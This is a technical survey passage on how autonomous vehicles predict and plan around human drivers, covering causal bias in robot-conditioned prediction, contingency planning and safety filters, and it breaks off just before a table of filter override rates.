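A robot can learn how drivers respond from recorded traffic instead of solving a game. In robot-conditioned prediction, a neural network takes in the scene and a candidate plan for the robot, and forecasts how everyone else will move if the robot follows that plan. This gives the planner its *h*(*r*) without assuming anything about drivers' rewards or who leads. But the recordings are of human drivers, who mostly merged when they could tell that the other driver would let them in.

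### Seeing a car go and making it go

Suppose 100 recordings each show a car and another driver heading for the same gap. Fifty of the other drivers will brake if the car goes, and fifty won't. The people driving the cars are good at telling which kind of driver they are facing, perhaps from a wave or a little extra space.

| | Car went | Car waited |
|---|---|---|
| **Yielding driver** | 45 | 5 |
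| **Other driver** | 5 | 45 |

The cars went 50 times, and the driver yielded in 45 of those cases. A model trained on the recordings therefore predicts that 90% of drivers will yield when the car goes. But if a robot can't tell the drivers apart and goes every time, only 50% will yield.

In the merge game, the 90% forecast makes going worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, which is more than the robot can get by waiting. But the actual probability is 50%, so going is really worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.5.

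The 90% figure is a correct description of the encounters in which a car went. The planner needs to know what happens when it makes the car go, whoever is in the other lane. Causal inference writes this as do(go), meaning that something outside the situation sets the action. If *k* is the kind of driver, the two probabilities are

P(yield | go) = Σ P(yield | go, *k*) P(*k* | go)

P(yield | do(go)) = Σ P(yield | go, *k*) P(*k*)

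with the sums running over the two kinds. They differ only in the weight on each kind. Yielding drivers make up 90% of the encounters in which a car went, but 50% of all encounters.

Waiting can look too good for the same reason. If yielding drivers also hang back when the robot waits, waiting leads to a stand-off with them and is worth 0 to the robot. The recorded cars mostly waited for drivers who don't yield, so waiting appears to be worth 0.9 when it is worth 0.5. Good drivers choose each action mainly where it works, so recordings of good driving make every action look better than it is.

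### Early robot-conditioned predictors

Researchers built many of these predictors between 2018 and 2021. Some, such as PRECOG (2019), predict everyone's movement one short step at a time, and a planner can fix the robot's steps in advance. Others predict whole trajectories in a single pass. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues trained a single-pass model on 19 million recorded driving scenes in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021). Giving the model one car's actual future path reduced its average error in forecasting the other cars by about 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres.

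That improvement doesn't show that the model had learned how drivers react. Tolstaya and colleagues give the example of two cars slowing side by side because a traffic light has changed. If the model's input specifies that one car will slow, it predicts that the other will too. A planner using this model could then treat its own braking as a way to make a neighbouring car brake.

They suggest checking the probability the model assigns to a plan before relying on its forecast for that plan. This would catch manoeuvres that rarely appear in the recordings, but not the error in the 100 encounters, because cars went in half of them.

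### Conditional and interventional prediction

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, distinguish conditional from interventional behaviour prediction. Conditional prediction estimates how people move given that the robot was observed to follow a trajectory *r*. Interventional prediction estimates how people move if something forces the robot to follow *r*. They describe the conditional forecast as the behaviour of a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance. An open-loop game with the robot as leader makes the same assumption.

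The difference is easiest to see when everyone moves in short steps and reacts only to what has already happened. Write *h*ₜ and *r*ₜ for the moves of the human and the robot at step *t*. Then

p(*h* | do(*r*)) = Π p(*h*ₜ | past)

p(*h* | *r*) ∝ Π p(*h*ₜ | past) · p(*r*ₜ | past)

The extra factor is the probability that a recorded driver in the robot's place would have made move *r*ₜ, given what the human had done so far. Hard acceleration is likely if the human has already slowed and unlikely otherwise. A conditional forecast for an accelerating robot therefore gives extra weight to futures in which the human slowed early.

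Tang and colleagues showed this with two simulated cars whose paths cross. The cars follow a standard driving model with random variation in acceleration. The car that would arrive sooner at its current speed has right of way, and the other aims to stop before the crossing. Both start 15 metres away, the human at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5. The robot would normally yield, but it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second.

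The conditional forecast was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. In simulations where the robot followed the same trajectory without reacting, the human sometimes didn't yield, and some runs ended in a collision. When the human did yield, they began braking much later than forecast.

If the human kept driving at 8 metres per second, the robot would gain right of way only after 0.75 seconds, when the human was nine metres from the crossing. The human would have no reason to slow before then. But the conditional forecast has the human braking earlier, because a normal driver in the robot's position would hardly ever accelerate like that unless the human had already braked.

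### Testing for leaks from the future

Nobody can rerun recorded traffic with a different robot plan, so Tang and colleagues devised a test that needs only the recordings. The robot's motion four seconds from now can't affect what people do in the next two seconds. If the robot's later motion improves a model's forecast of people's earlier motion, the model is using information that the people didn't have.

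The test uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A contributor's share is the average improvement from adding it to every combination of the others. Tang and colleagues split the robot's six-second future into three equal segments and calculated how much each improved the forecast for the first two seconds. To leave out a segment, they replaced it with samples from a model that forecasts the robot's motion.

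They applied the test to Trajectron++, a 2020 predictor, on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. Trajectron++ feeds the robot's plan into its forecast step by step, which causes no leak. But it also summarises the whole plan at the start and uses the summary to help choose how the scene will develop. They tested the original model and a version that blocked this use of the summary. The table shows how much each segment reduced the error in people's forecast positions at two seconds.

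| Robot's motion during | Original model | Second route blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 3.3 cm | 1.6 cm |
| 2–4 seconds | 1.2 cm | 0.0 cm |
| 4–6 seconds | 1.1 cm | 0.0 cm |

About 40% of the original model's improvement came from robot motion that hadn't happened yet. The distances are small, but they are averages over a dataset in which most driving involves little interaction. They show that the leak exists but don't measure how often it would cause a dangerous plan. Tang and colleagues say that measuring the consequences would require running the model in live driving.

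### Why accuracy scores can favour the wrong model

Researchers usually test a predictor on more recordings. The drivers in those recordings also reacted to one another, so the true futures follow the conditional distribution. In the 50 of the 100 encounters where the car went, a model that forecasts 90% yielding gets an average log-likelihood of −0.33, and a model that forecasts 50% gets −0.69. The first model has the better score, even though it would lead the robot into a crash.

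The same thing happened with Trajectron++, but only in its likelihood score. Compared with a version that received no robot plan, the original model improved this score by 13.4% and the blocked version by 4.8%. The original and blocked versions had almost identical distance errors, and the blocked version was slightly better at forecasting final positions. Ranking the models by likelihood would have favored the original, which has the leak. Tang and colleagues propose that, before comparing accuracy, benchmarks exclude any model in which the later segments have a noticeable effect.

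### What forecasting step by step can't fix

A model can avoid the leak by generating everyone's motion one step at a time. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method borrowed from language models. It turns each trajectory into a series of discrete half-second moves and predicts every vehicle's next move from everyone's previous moves. To test a plan, the planner fixes the robot's moves and samples everyone else's. Nobody can react to a move within the same half-second, which is roughly the time a driver needs to lift a foot from the accelerator.

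How much this helps depends on how the recorded drivers knew when to go. Suppose the yielding drivers in the 100 encounters slowed during the first second and the cars went during the next. A step-by-step model forecasts that half the drivers will slow, whatever the robot does later, and then predicts that only those drivers will yield, which gives the correct 50%.

Now suppose the yielding drivers waved, but the recordings don't show it. The model's training data show only that when cars went, drivers then yielded 90% of the time. The model therefore still forecasts 90%, even though no information has leaked from the future. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden causes prevent their model from learning causal relationships directly from recordings. Recording more cues would help, but a robot must also detect them on the road.

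### Choosing the driver's actions along with the robot's

A robot can also be too optimistic even when its probabilities are correct. This happens in some systems that treat driving as sequence modelling, in which a single network learns to continue a sequence of situations, actions and rewards. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examines two of them. Trajectory Transformer generates possible sequences and keeps those with the highest reward. Decision Transformer takes a target reward and outputs the action most likely to achieve it.

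The robot controls only its own part of the sequence. In an example from Villaflor and colleagues, one action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 and the other to 6 or 4, with equal odds in each case. The second action has a better average reward (5 versus 0) and a better worst case. But the best single sequence ends in 10, so both systems pick the first action. In the merge game, the best sequence is the robot going and the driver yielding. A system that looks for the best sequence will go even if it correctly predicts that half of drivers won't yield.

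Their remedy, SPLT Transformer, uses one network for the robot's behaviour and another for how the world responds. Each network has at most 16 settings, which represent different ways of driving or different responses. The planner combines every behaviour *i* with every response *j*, predicts the reward *R*ᵢⱼ and solves

maximise over *i*: the minimum over *j* of *R*ᵢⱼ

The robot can no longer choose a convenient response to go with its plan. In the two-action example, it compares −10 with 4 and picks the second action.

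Villaflor and colleagues first tested this in a simulation where the robot follows another car. Half the time the car in front brakes hard at the last moment, and half the time it speeds away. The robot earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash.

| Method | Average reward | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest target | 28.5 | 50% |
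| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |

When given the highest target, Decision Transformer crashed every time the car in front braked. This is clear evidence of the bias, though the task was designed to expose it.

The advantage was less clear in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. In a town that wasn't in the training data, SPLT Transformer completed 96.3% of routes, compared with 89.0% for Trajectory Transformer and 92.0% for Decision Transformer with the highest target. But Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target reached 96.0%, and a conventional reinforcement learning method reached 99.0%. On a harder set of routes, the hand-tuned Decision Transformer scored 70.4 and SPLT Transformer 68.5, which is well within the variation between training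 runs. Tuning the target requires trying the system in the test conditions, which is a good reason to prefer a method that doesn't need this tuning.

Planning for the worst response can also bring back the freezing robot problem. In the merge game, the worst result of going is −10 and the worst result of waiting is 0, so the robot waits however rare non-yielding drivers are. It goes only if the response network rules out a non-yielding driver based on the observations so far.

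### Planners that assume a shared objective

Joint optimisation also chooses the driver's actions, since it solves

minimise over *r* and *h*: *c*(*r*, *h*)

*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look et al., 2026) describes this approach as assuming that all vehicles follow one driving objective, which leads to a single solution for everyone. In the merge game, the total payoff is highest when one side goes and the other yields, so the planner always picks one of these cooperative outcomes. If it gives the robot's payoff even slightly more weight, it picks the one in which the robot goes.

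The planner expects braking because it chooses *h*, not because it forecasts braking from recorded behaviour. Better traffic data won't correct that expectation unless the planner also stops choosing *h*. The approach was still in use in 2025. Distelzweig and colleagues describe HPP, a planner from that year, as starting from a joint prediction instead of considering several possible futures.

### What planners do in 2026

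Researchers still publish predictors that take the robot's plan as an input. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) presents one that forecasts the surrounding vehicles separately for each candidate plan, without needing the robot's exact future trajectory. Using a less exact plan doesn't remove the bias by itself, because recorded drivers also tended to plan to go when they expected the other driver to yield.

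Some new planners do forecast step by step. INTERACT uses an existing predictor called SMART and, after each step, replaces the robot's predicted move with the planned one. This leaves out the factor p(*r*ₜ | past), as an interventional forecast should. Distelzweig and colleagues call their method "exact conditioning", but exact conditioning would include that factor.

INTERACT can still be too optimistic in other ways. To save computing time, it makes one forecast for each of five basic manoeuvres, then adjusts each manoeuvre while keeping its forecast fixed. A penalty keeps the adjusted plan close to the original. Without this penalty, the robot's progress score on a set of difficult simulated scenarios rose by 4.0 points, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3. The planner had moved to trajectories for which the forecast reactions no longer applied.

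A planner can also be too optimistic if it samples only one future for each manoeuvre. Suppose three of the five manoeuvres enter the gap, and the driver has a 50% chance of yielding in each forecast. If the samples are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that the driver yields in at least one of the three. A planner that picks the manoeuvre with the best sampled outcome will then often enter the gap. Trajectory Transformer is too optimistic for the same reason.

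Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, reduce this risk by sampling several futures for each plan. Their planner, which also uses SMART, estimates the probability of a collision across the samples and adds a large penalty if that probability exceeds a threshold. They compared it with simpler versions in a simulated merge from a slip road, running each version 20 times among simulated drivers who varied in how cooperative they were.

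| Forecast used by the planner | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Several futures for each plan | 0% |
| Only the most likely future for each plan | 20% |
| Several futures, with fixed probabilities | 15% |
| Conditioned only on the robot's previous plan | 25% |
| Independent of the robot's plan | 10% |

All the versions used the same predictor, so forecasting step by step wasn't enough to prevent collisions. The driver yields in the most likely future whenever the probability of yielding is above 50%, but going in the merge game is worthwhile only when that probability is above about 85%. The test is small, though. A planner with a true collision rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a collision.

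### Collecting evidence about actions nobody took

Recordings also show few of the collisions that could have happened. In the five encounters where a car went in front of a driver who wouldn't normally yield, somebody probably braked hard or swerved. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) studies how this affects world models, which generate video of what would happen if the car followed a given trajectory. When two existing models were given footage from just before real accidents, they often generated futures with no collision.

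They trained a new model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and footage from an accident dataset. It predicted the collisions more faithfully and raised few false alarms in routine driving. The added footage fixes the shortage of collisions in the training data, but accident videos are also a selected sample. A model can learn from them what a collision looks like without learning how often a driver would fail to yield to this robot.

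*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that recordings contain outcomes only for the actions people took. It recommends stating the causal assumptions behind a forecast and, where possible, testing them with interactive simulation, controlled experiments or natural experiments. If the cars in the 100 encounters had decided whether to go by tossing a coin, about 25 would have gone in front of each kind of driver, and the recordings would have given the correct 50%.

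Randomising whether a car pulls out in front of traffic would be dangerous, but researchers can safely randomise its behaviour in a simulator, or on the road when either choice leaves plenty of room. The data behind Sadigh's planner already had the same advantage as randomised data, because the automated cars followed precomputed routes regardless of the kind of driver beside them.

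## How can a robot keep its options open until a person's choice is clear?

If half of drivers yield in the merge game, even a robot with a correct forecast has only poor options. It loses 3.5 on average by going and gets 0.5 by waiting. But it rarely has to choose immediately. A car can move a little towards the gap and still pull back, and a second later the robot can see whether the other driver has slowed. A contingency plan allows for this by having one shared beginning and a separate continuation for each way the person may act.

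### One beginning, several continuations

Suppose the robot has a list of hypotheses about a driver, such as "will yield" and "won't yield". Its belief *b*(*k*) is the probability it gives to hypothesis *k*. Write *r*ₖ for the robot's trajectory if *k* turns out to be true, and *h*ₖ for the driver's motion in that case. The planner then solves

minimise over all the *r*ₖ: Σ *b*(*k*) · *c*(*r*ₖ, *h*ₖ), where all the *r*ₖ are identical until the branching time

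The branching time is when the robot expects to know which hypothesis is true. Until then it has to act the same way under all of them, because it can't tell them apart. The best first actions leave a good continuation for every hypothesis, with more weight on the more likely ones.

The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the latest observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. If a driver who will yield is nine times as likely to slow slightly as one who won't, a slight slowing raises the robot's belief that the driver will yield from 50% to 90%. A second, independent observation of the same kind raises it to about 99%.

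*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) shows that two common ways of planning are extreme cases of this problem. If the plans branch immediately, the robot has a complete plan for each hypothesis and must commit to one, usually the most likely. If they branch only at the very end, the robot follows a single path that has to be safe whichever hypothesis is true.

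In one example, a pedestrian in the middle of the road may carry on or turn back. A car that plans for the most likely future steers to one side and may hit a pedestrian who turns back. A car that must find one path that is safe in both futures brakes hard, because both sides of the road look blocked. A car with a contingency plan slows a little and stays ready to pass on either side.

### Creeping forward in the merge game

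Suppose the robot can creep towards the gap for a penalty of 0.2, see which kind of driver it faces, and then go or wait. As before, yielding drivers also wait if the robot waits, which leads to a stand-off.

| Robot's plan | Payoff with a yielding driver | Payoff with other drivers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 3 | −10 | −3.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Creep, then choose | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

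A robot that must use one path for both kinds of driver waits and gets 0.5. Planning for the most likely future is no better than tossing a coin here. If 60% of drivers yielded, a robot that planned this way would go every time and lose 2.2 on average.

The value of creeping depends on how accurately the robot can tell whether the driver will yield. If its observation is right with probability *a*, creeping and then acting on the observation is worth 7*a* − 5.2, which is 1.1 at 90% accuracy and 0.4 at 80%. Below about 81%, the robot would do better to wait from the start. The value falls quickly because the robot crashes whenever it mistakes a determined driver for a yielding one.

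Creeping may also change what the driver does. Suppose that, of 50 drivers who wouldn't normally yield, ten give way because the robot's front is already in their lane. The robot's average rises from 1.8 to 2.0, but each of those ten drivers gets 1 instead of 3. Drivers who would have yielded anyway gain from the creeping, getting 1 instead of the 0 they would get in a stand-off. The robot's payoff goes up in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the robot has learned what drivers wanted or pushed them into something else.

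### Early planners and learned contingencies

Hardy and Campbell published a contingency planner for road vehicles in 2010 and a fuller version in 2013. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (Chen, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) describes it as optimising one trajectory for each way the scene might develop. *RACP* (Mustafa, Ornia and colleagues, 2025) criticises this planner and several later ones for keeping the probability of each possibility fixed. If the uncertainty lasts longer than such a planner assumes, the robot may follow the wrong trajectory and crash.

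Rhinehart and colleagues call these early planners passively contingent. The robot prepares for different forecasts, but the forecasts don't depend on what it does, so it has no reason to creep forward to see how a driver responds. A contingency plan can therefore be a form of predict-then-plan. In an actively contingent plan, each *h*ₖ also depends on *r*ₖ.

Their own planner is actively contingent and learns its model of drivers from recorded trajectories. At each time step, the model computes every vehicle's next position from all the earlier positions and a random number. In the simplest version, the next position is

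typical position given everything so far + spread × random number

The model draws all the random numbers when it forecasts traffic, but when the robot plans, it chooses its own numbers and leaves the others random. The robot's path can still change after it chooses its numbers, because the typical position at each step depends on what the other driver has just done. If the robot's numbers are all zero, for example, it does the typical thing at every step. At a left turn, that might mean turning if the oncoming driver has slowed and waiting otherwise. A short list of numbers thus describes a tree of reactions, and the plan can branch at every step without a set branching time.

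Rhinehart and colleagues tested the planner on common driving tasks in the CARLA simulator, including the left turn. They report that planners without contingencies, several of them based on neural networks, failed at these tasks, while their planner did significantly better. The tasks were designed to require contingent behaviour, so the result shows what planners without contingencies can't do, but not how often ordinary traffic requires such behaviour.

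### Two trees and causal consistency

Tree policy planning, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses one tree of trajectory segments the robot could drive and another of ways the surrounding traffic could develop. Both trees have the same stages. The planner works backwards from the last stage, choosing the robot's best next segment for each way the traffic might have developed. The merge-game table uses the same calculation with two stages and two kinds of driver.

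The traffic tree comes from a neural network that takes the robot's plan as an input, so the network must be causally consistent. This means that if two robot plans are identical up to some stage, their forecasts must also be identical up to that stage. For example, if the robot creeps for one second in both plans, then goes in one and waits in the other, the network must forecast the same first second for both. This prevents later parts of the robot's plan from affecting earlier forecasts, a problem Tang and colleagues found in Trajectron++. A network that forecasts stage by stage is causally consistent if it uses the same random draws for plans that share a beginning.

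Chen and colleagues tested the planner in 100 simulated scenes based on recorded city traffic, with extra cars added near the robot to create more interaction. They compared it with a planner that planned to avoid collisions in every predicted future and another that did so only for the most likely one. All three used the same candidate segments and forecasts. The table shows the percentage of time steps the robot spent in collision.

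| Forecasting network | Tree policy | Safe in all futures | Likeliest future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasterized | 0.46% | 0.80% | 1.23% |
| PredictionNet | 1.02% | 1.34% | 1.60% |
| Agentformer | 0.97% | 1.08% | 2.52% |
| Agentformer, resampled at every step | 3.92% | 1.40% | 1.04% |

Tree policy planning did best of the planners with the first three networks and covered about as much ground as the others. It did worst with the fourth, which was about as accurate as the ordinary Agentformer but drew new random samples each time the robot replanned. Chen and colleagues suspect that its successive forecasts didn't match. A robot that puts off a decision needs the next forecast to contain the branches it prepared for, so inconsistent forecasts hurt it more than they hurt a robot that commits early. The rasterized network had the largest forecasting errors of the first three but the fewest collisions,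 so average error was again a poor guide to planning performance.

Another doubt comes from how Chen and colleagues trained the networks. To cover robot plans that weren't in the recordings, they altered the recorded plan slightly, kept the other drivers' recorded motion as the target, and penalised forecasts in which those drivers hit the robot. This penalty trains a network to predict that other drivers will avoid the robot, whether or not they would.

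### Choosing when to branch

In a contingency game, each hypothetical driver has their own goal and responds to the branch the robot has prepared for them. The robot minimises its average cost over all the hypothetical drivers. Peters and colleagues solve for a Nash equilibrium between the robot and the whole set of drivers.

They also propose a rule for choosing the branching time. For each hypothesis, the robot simulates the person moving exactly as predicted and updates its belief at each step. It counts the steps until it is nearly certain, or about 96% sure when there are two hypotheses. The branching time is the longest of these counts. If a yielding and a determined driver would behave alike for the next two seconds, the shared beginning lasts at least that long.

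Peters and colleagues simulated the pedestrian example and overtaking on a highway from 70 starting states, with five levels of randomness in how people moved. The planners that considered several hypotheses failed in fewer than 1% of runs, and those that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often. The contingency game also achieved better objective values than a planner that treated the uncertainty as lasting throughout. But the simulated people followed solutions of the same game the robot was solving, so the simulations tested the planner with a nearly perfect model of people.

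RACP, by Mustafa, Ornia and colleagues, adds a limit on risk, which it calculates by multiplying the probability of a collision by a severity score that rises with the speed of impact. It rejects trajectories whose risk exceeds 5%. The shared beginning must stay within this limit for every hypothesis, while each continuation must do so only for its own hypothesis.

In 30 simulated overtaking runs, RACP completed the manoeuvre safely. The planner that needed one path for all futures never completed it. The planner that considered only the most likely future was the least cautious and collided in some runs. The results were similar in 100 runs at a T-junction and 100 at a crossroads, each with two or more other vehicles. RACP saved time by delaying braking, so it stopped closer to other vehicles and braked harder when it had to yield. People nearby might find that alarming, but the simulation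 didn't measure this.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the branching time must be estimated during the drive, but much of the difference comes from the fixed times they tested. Peters and colleagues found that their planner's advantage depended on estimating it, but their fixed alternative assumed certainty after a single step of 0.2 seconds. At the RACP junction, a fixed time of 2.4 seconds, near the middle of RACP's five-second plan, did almost as well as one chosen with knowledge of the drivers' true intentions. RACP also did badly with early branching, and at 2.0 seconds or less it sometimes found no trajectory under the risk cap. If a robot expects to know a person's intention too soon, it drives into positions that are safe only if that expectation is correct.

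### Averaging over futures with CoPlanner

*CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates trajectories by gradually removing noise from random ones. The model generates three versions of the next four seconds for the robot and the traffic together, then extends each to eight seconds in three different ways. The planner scores each of the robot's possible continuations against all three traffic futures, weighted equally, and picks the plan with the best average score.

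CoPlanner's plan is only partly a contingency plan by the definition used here, because it scores the same continuation against every future. In the merge game, after creeping, "go" would score −3.5 on average and "wait" 0.5, so the scores would show no benefit from creeping forward. A full contingency plan pairs "go" with the driver who yields and "wait" with the one who doesn't, for an average of 2 before subtracting the penalty for creeping. CoPlanner can still switch when it replans, but its scores leave out the benefit of being able to switch.

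Zhong and colleagues tested CoPlanner on nuPlan, a driving benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort into a score from 0 to 100. On 1,118 scenarios with reactive traffic, CoPlanner scored 93.13, while PDM-Closed, the simple planner that assumes everyone keeps their current velocity, scored 92.12. On 272 scenarios chosen for difficulty, CoPlanner scored 78.59, below a competing diffusion planner's 82.00.

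Averaging over several futures contributed little to the overall score. Judging eight-second plans against a single future gave a score of 91.97, but judging only the first four seconds gave 92.95, 0.18 below the full method. The benefits were clearer for comfort, which rose from 92.67 to 94.28, and for the score for keeping a safe time to collision, which rose from 93.38 to 94.81.

### Acting in order to learn

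A contingency game assumes that the person's intention will become clear at the branching time whatever the robot does. But when a robot creeps forward, its own movement produces the evidence of that intention. According to Peters and colleagues, games that model this effect exactly are generally intractable, since the planner would have to track how every action might change its belief.

Sadigh and colleagues' *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016) simplifies the problem by rewarding the robot for learning. The robot maximises

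its driving reward + a weight × the expected fall in uncertainty about the driver

An autonomous car can, for instance, nudge into the next lane to find out whether the driver there is paying attention. In simulation and in a study with human drivers, such probing identified driving styles better than passive observation did.

A reward for information can also lead a robot to seek information that doesn't affect its decision. Uncertainty here is usually measured as entropy, in bits, and a 50% belief has one bit. In the merge game, an observation with 90% accuracy removes about 0.53 bits and one with 75% accuracy removes about 0.19. But after the less accurate observation, the robot should wait whatever it saw, so it has edged towards the driver for no benefit.

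The 2026 planner by Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues forecasts several responses to each candidate plan. It has no separate reward for gaining information, but an assertive plan often leads to a clearer forecast. If the forecast shifts towards the driver yielding, the estimated collision risk falls and the planner favours that plan.

They also tested the planner in two simulated situations besides the slip road, again with drivers of varying cooperativeness. When changing lanes in dense traffic, it completed 75% of merges, compared with 37.5% for a predict-then-plan version and 56% to 63% for three other versions. The paper reports 20 runs for each, but 37.5% of 20 isn't a whole number, and the percentages fit 16 runs better. In a left turn across traffic, the planner had no collisions and got stuck in 5% of runs. The other versions collided in 5% to 10% of runs (one or two out of 20) and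 got stuck in 10% to 30%.

These results don't distinguish between learning a driver's intention and pressuring the driver to yield. The planner optimises one sequence of controls at a time, without separate continuations for different driver responses, so it can't account for the benefit of choosing later with better information. It favours assertive plans because they are forecast to lead to a safer outcome, which can happen by making the driver yield. To tell learning and pressure apart, researchers could check whether drivers who would otherwise have gone first still do so after the robot has probed them.

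### More people, more branches

The number of branches grows quickly with the number of people. At the RACP junction, two cars with two possible intentions each gave four combinations. Five people with three intentions each would give 243. The size of a contingency game grows with the number of combinations, and the time to solve it generally grows with the cube of that size. Each later decision stage also multiplies the branches. The trees in Chen and colleagues' tests had two stages with up to four branches each, so one robot plan could lead to 16 futures, and a third stage would raise that to 64.

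Forecasting can take longer than planning. In their unoptimised code, choosing the policy took 11 milliseconds, but producing forecasts for all the robot's candidate plans took between 150 milliseconds and 5 seconds, depending on the network.

People also decide at different times. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) uses one branching time for everyone. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) allows a separate branching time for each person, which can also depend on what the robot has already learned about the others. A robot could then pass a pedestrian who has clearly stopped while still waiting to see what a cyclist does.

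A robot can become almost certain of the best hypothesis on its list even if none is true, because the probabilities in its belief always add up to one. Faster computers won't fix this. Suppose the list contains only "will yield" and "won't yield", and a driver who hasn't seen the robot slows down to read a road sign. Slowing fits "will yield" much better, so after two or three observations the robot is nearly sure and goes. The driver then speeds up again. Peters and colleagues' planner relies on a fixed list, and they leave finding suitable hypotheses automatically to future work.

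## What protects people when the robot's model of them is wrong?

A robot will misjudge a driver who slows to read a road sign if its hypotheses don't include that behavior, however carefully it plans. The danger depends on the planning method. A predict-then-plan robot with a wrong forecast may wait for someone who isn't coming, or move into the path of someone it predicted would be elsewhere. An interaction-aware robot can make the same mistakes, but it may also enter a gap because it expects the driver behind to brake, and end up in the way if the driver doesn't.

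A robot can protect people from errors in its model of them in two main ways. It can widen its forecast when people stop behaving as the model predicts, or it can guard against everything they could physically do.

### Treating β as confidence in the model

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat β, the reliability parameter in the noisily rational model, as unknown and estimate it while the robot moves. They take a low β as a sign that the model fits the person's behavior poorly, whatever the reason. For example, someone walking around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but the detour looks random to a robot that can't see the spill.

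After each action the person takes, the robot updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule. Suppose the person's goal is five metres straight ahead, and each step takes them one metre forwards, backwards, left or right. The reward for a step is minus the total distance they walk if they take that step and then go straight to the goal. That is −5 for a step forwards, −6.1 for a step to either side and −7 for a step backwards. The robot initially gives β = 2 and β = 0.2 a 50% probability each.

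The person steps left. The model gives this step a probability of 8.95% if β = 2 and 24.5% if β = 0.2, so the probability of β = 2 falls to 0.0895 / (0.0895 + 0.245), or 27%. A second step left lowers it to 9%. The predicted probability of a step forwards was 56% before the first step and is 34% after the second, so the robot has to leave more room in the other directions.

The full method uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts older observations, so confidence can recover. The planner rejects a trajectory if the probability of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment along it. This limit applies to each moment separately, so a trajectory with a 1% risk at each of ten moments could have a total risk of up to 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is an optimistic approximation of the total risk, and rely on replanning to respond if the risk starts to rise.

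They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter, comparing the adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill unknown to the robot, the adaptive robot generally kept further away from them and still arrived sooner than the other two. When people headed for an unknown goal, it arrived several seconds sooner while keeping similar distances. But the recorded walkers couldn't react to the robot, and the method, a form of predict-then-plan, assumes that people don't.

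*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method on a real robot among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. With several people in the room, the wider forecasts covered most of the free space and made the robot too cautious. The researchers restored the free space by excluding fast movement from the forecasts for anyone standing still, but this removed protection against someone who suddenly sets off. They also saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. People often changed course in response to the robot, and the model doesn't represent this.

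### Guarding against everything a person could do

Confidence-aware prediction widens its forecast only after it has evidence that its model of the person is wrong, and the person can step into the robot's path before then. Worst-case methods identify the situations in which the robot can still avoid a collision whatever the person does, so they don't need a forecast.

One way is to calculate the person's forward reachable set, which contains every place they could get to. Someone who can walk at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 7.5 metres after five seconds, so a robot that avoids the whole circle can hardly move indoors. Backward reachability is less restrictive because it takes into account that the robot can brake or swerve later. It gives each joint state *x* of the robot and the person a value

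*V*(*x*) = min { *g*(*x*), max over *r* of min over *h* of *V*(next state) }

Here *r* and *h* are single actions, and *g*(*x*) is the margin to a collision, which is negative if the robot and the person have collided. At each step, the robot takes its best action and the person takes the worst one for the robot. *V*(*x*) is therefore the margin the robot can guarantee from then on. The states where *V*(*x*) is negative form the backward reachable tube, from which a sufficiently hostile person could cause a collision despite the robot's best actions.

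A safety filter uses this set to override a planner. The planner controls the robot until the robot reaches the edge of the unsafe set, and the filter then substitutes the action that best avoids a collision. This protects people even if the planner's forecast of their reactions is too optimistic.

Because the filter guards against any driver swerving into the robot, it will keep the robot out of most gaps in dense traffic, which brings back the freezing robot problem. Even with one person present, the safety buffer in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) made a simulated indoor robot take wider detours or wait longer.

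### Relaxing the worst case when the model fits

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combines the two protections. The robot models the driver as a noisily rational player in a Stackelberg game. It uses the driver's recent motion to estimate β and whether the driver is leading or following. It then discards very unlikely trajectories and guards against the full range of acceleration and steering in the rest. If the driver is clearly following, this range is narrow. If neither role explains the driver's motion, β falls, all trajectories become about equally likely, and the robot returns to full worst-case protection.

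The researchers simulated 20 encounters for each combination of driver and road. The table shows how often the filter took control from the planner (the override rate).

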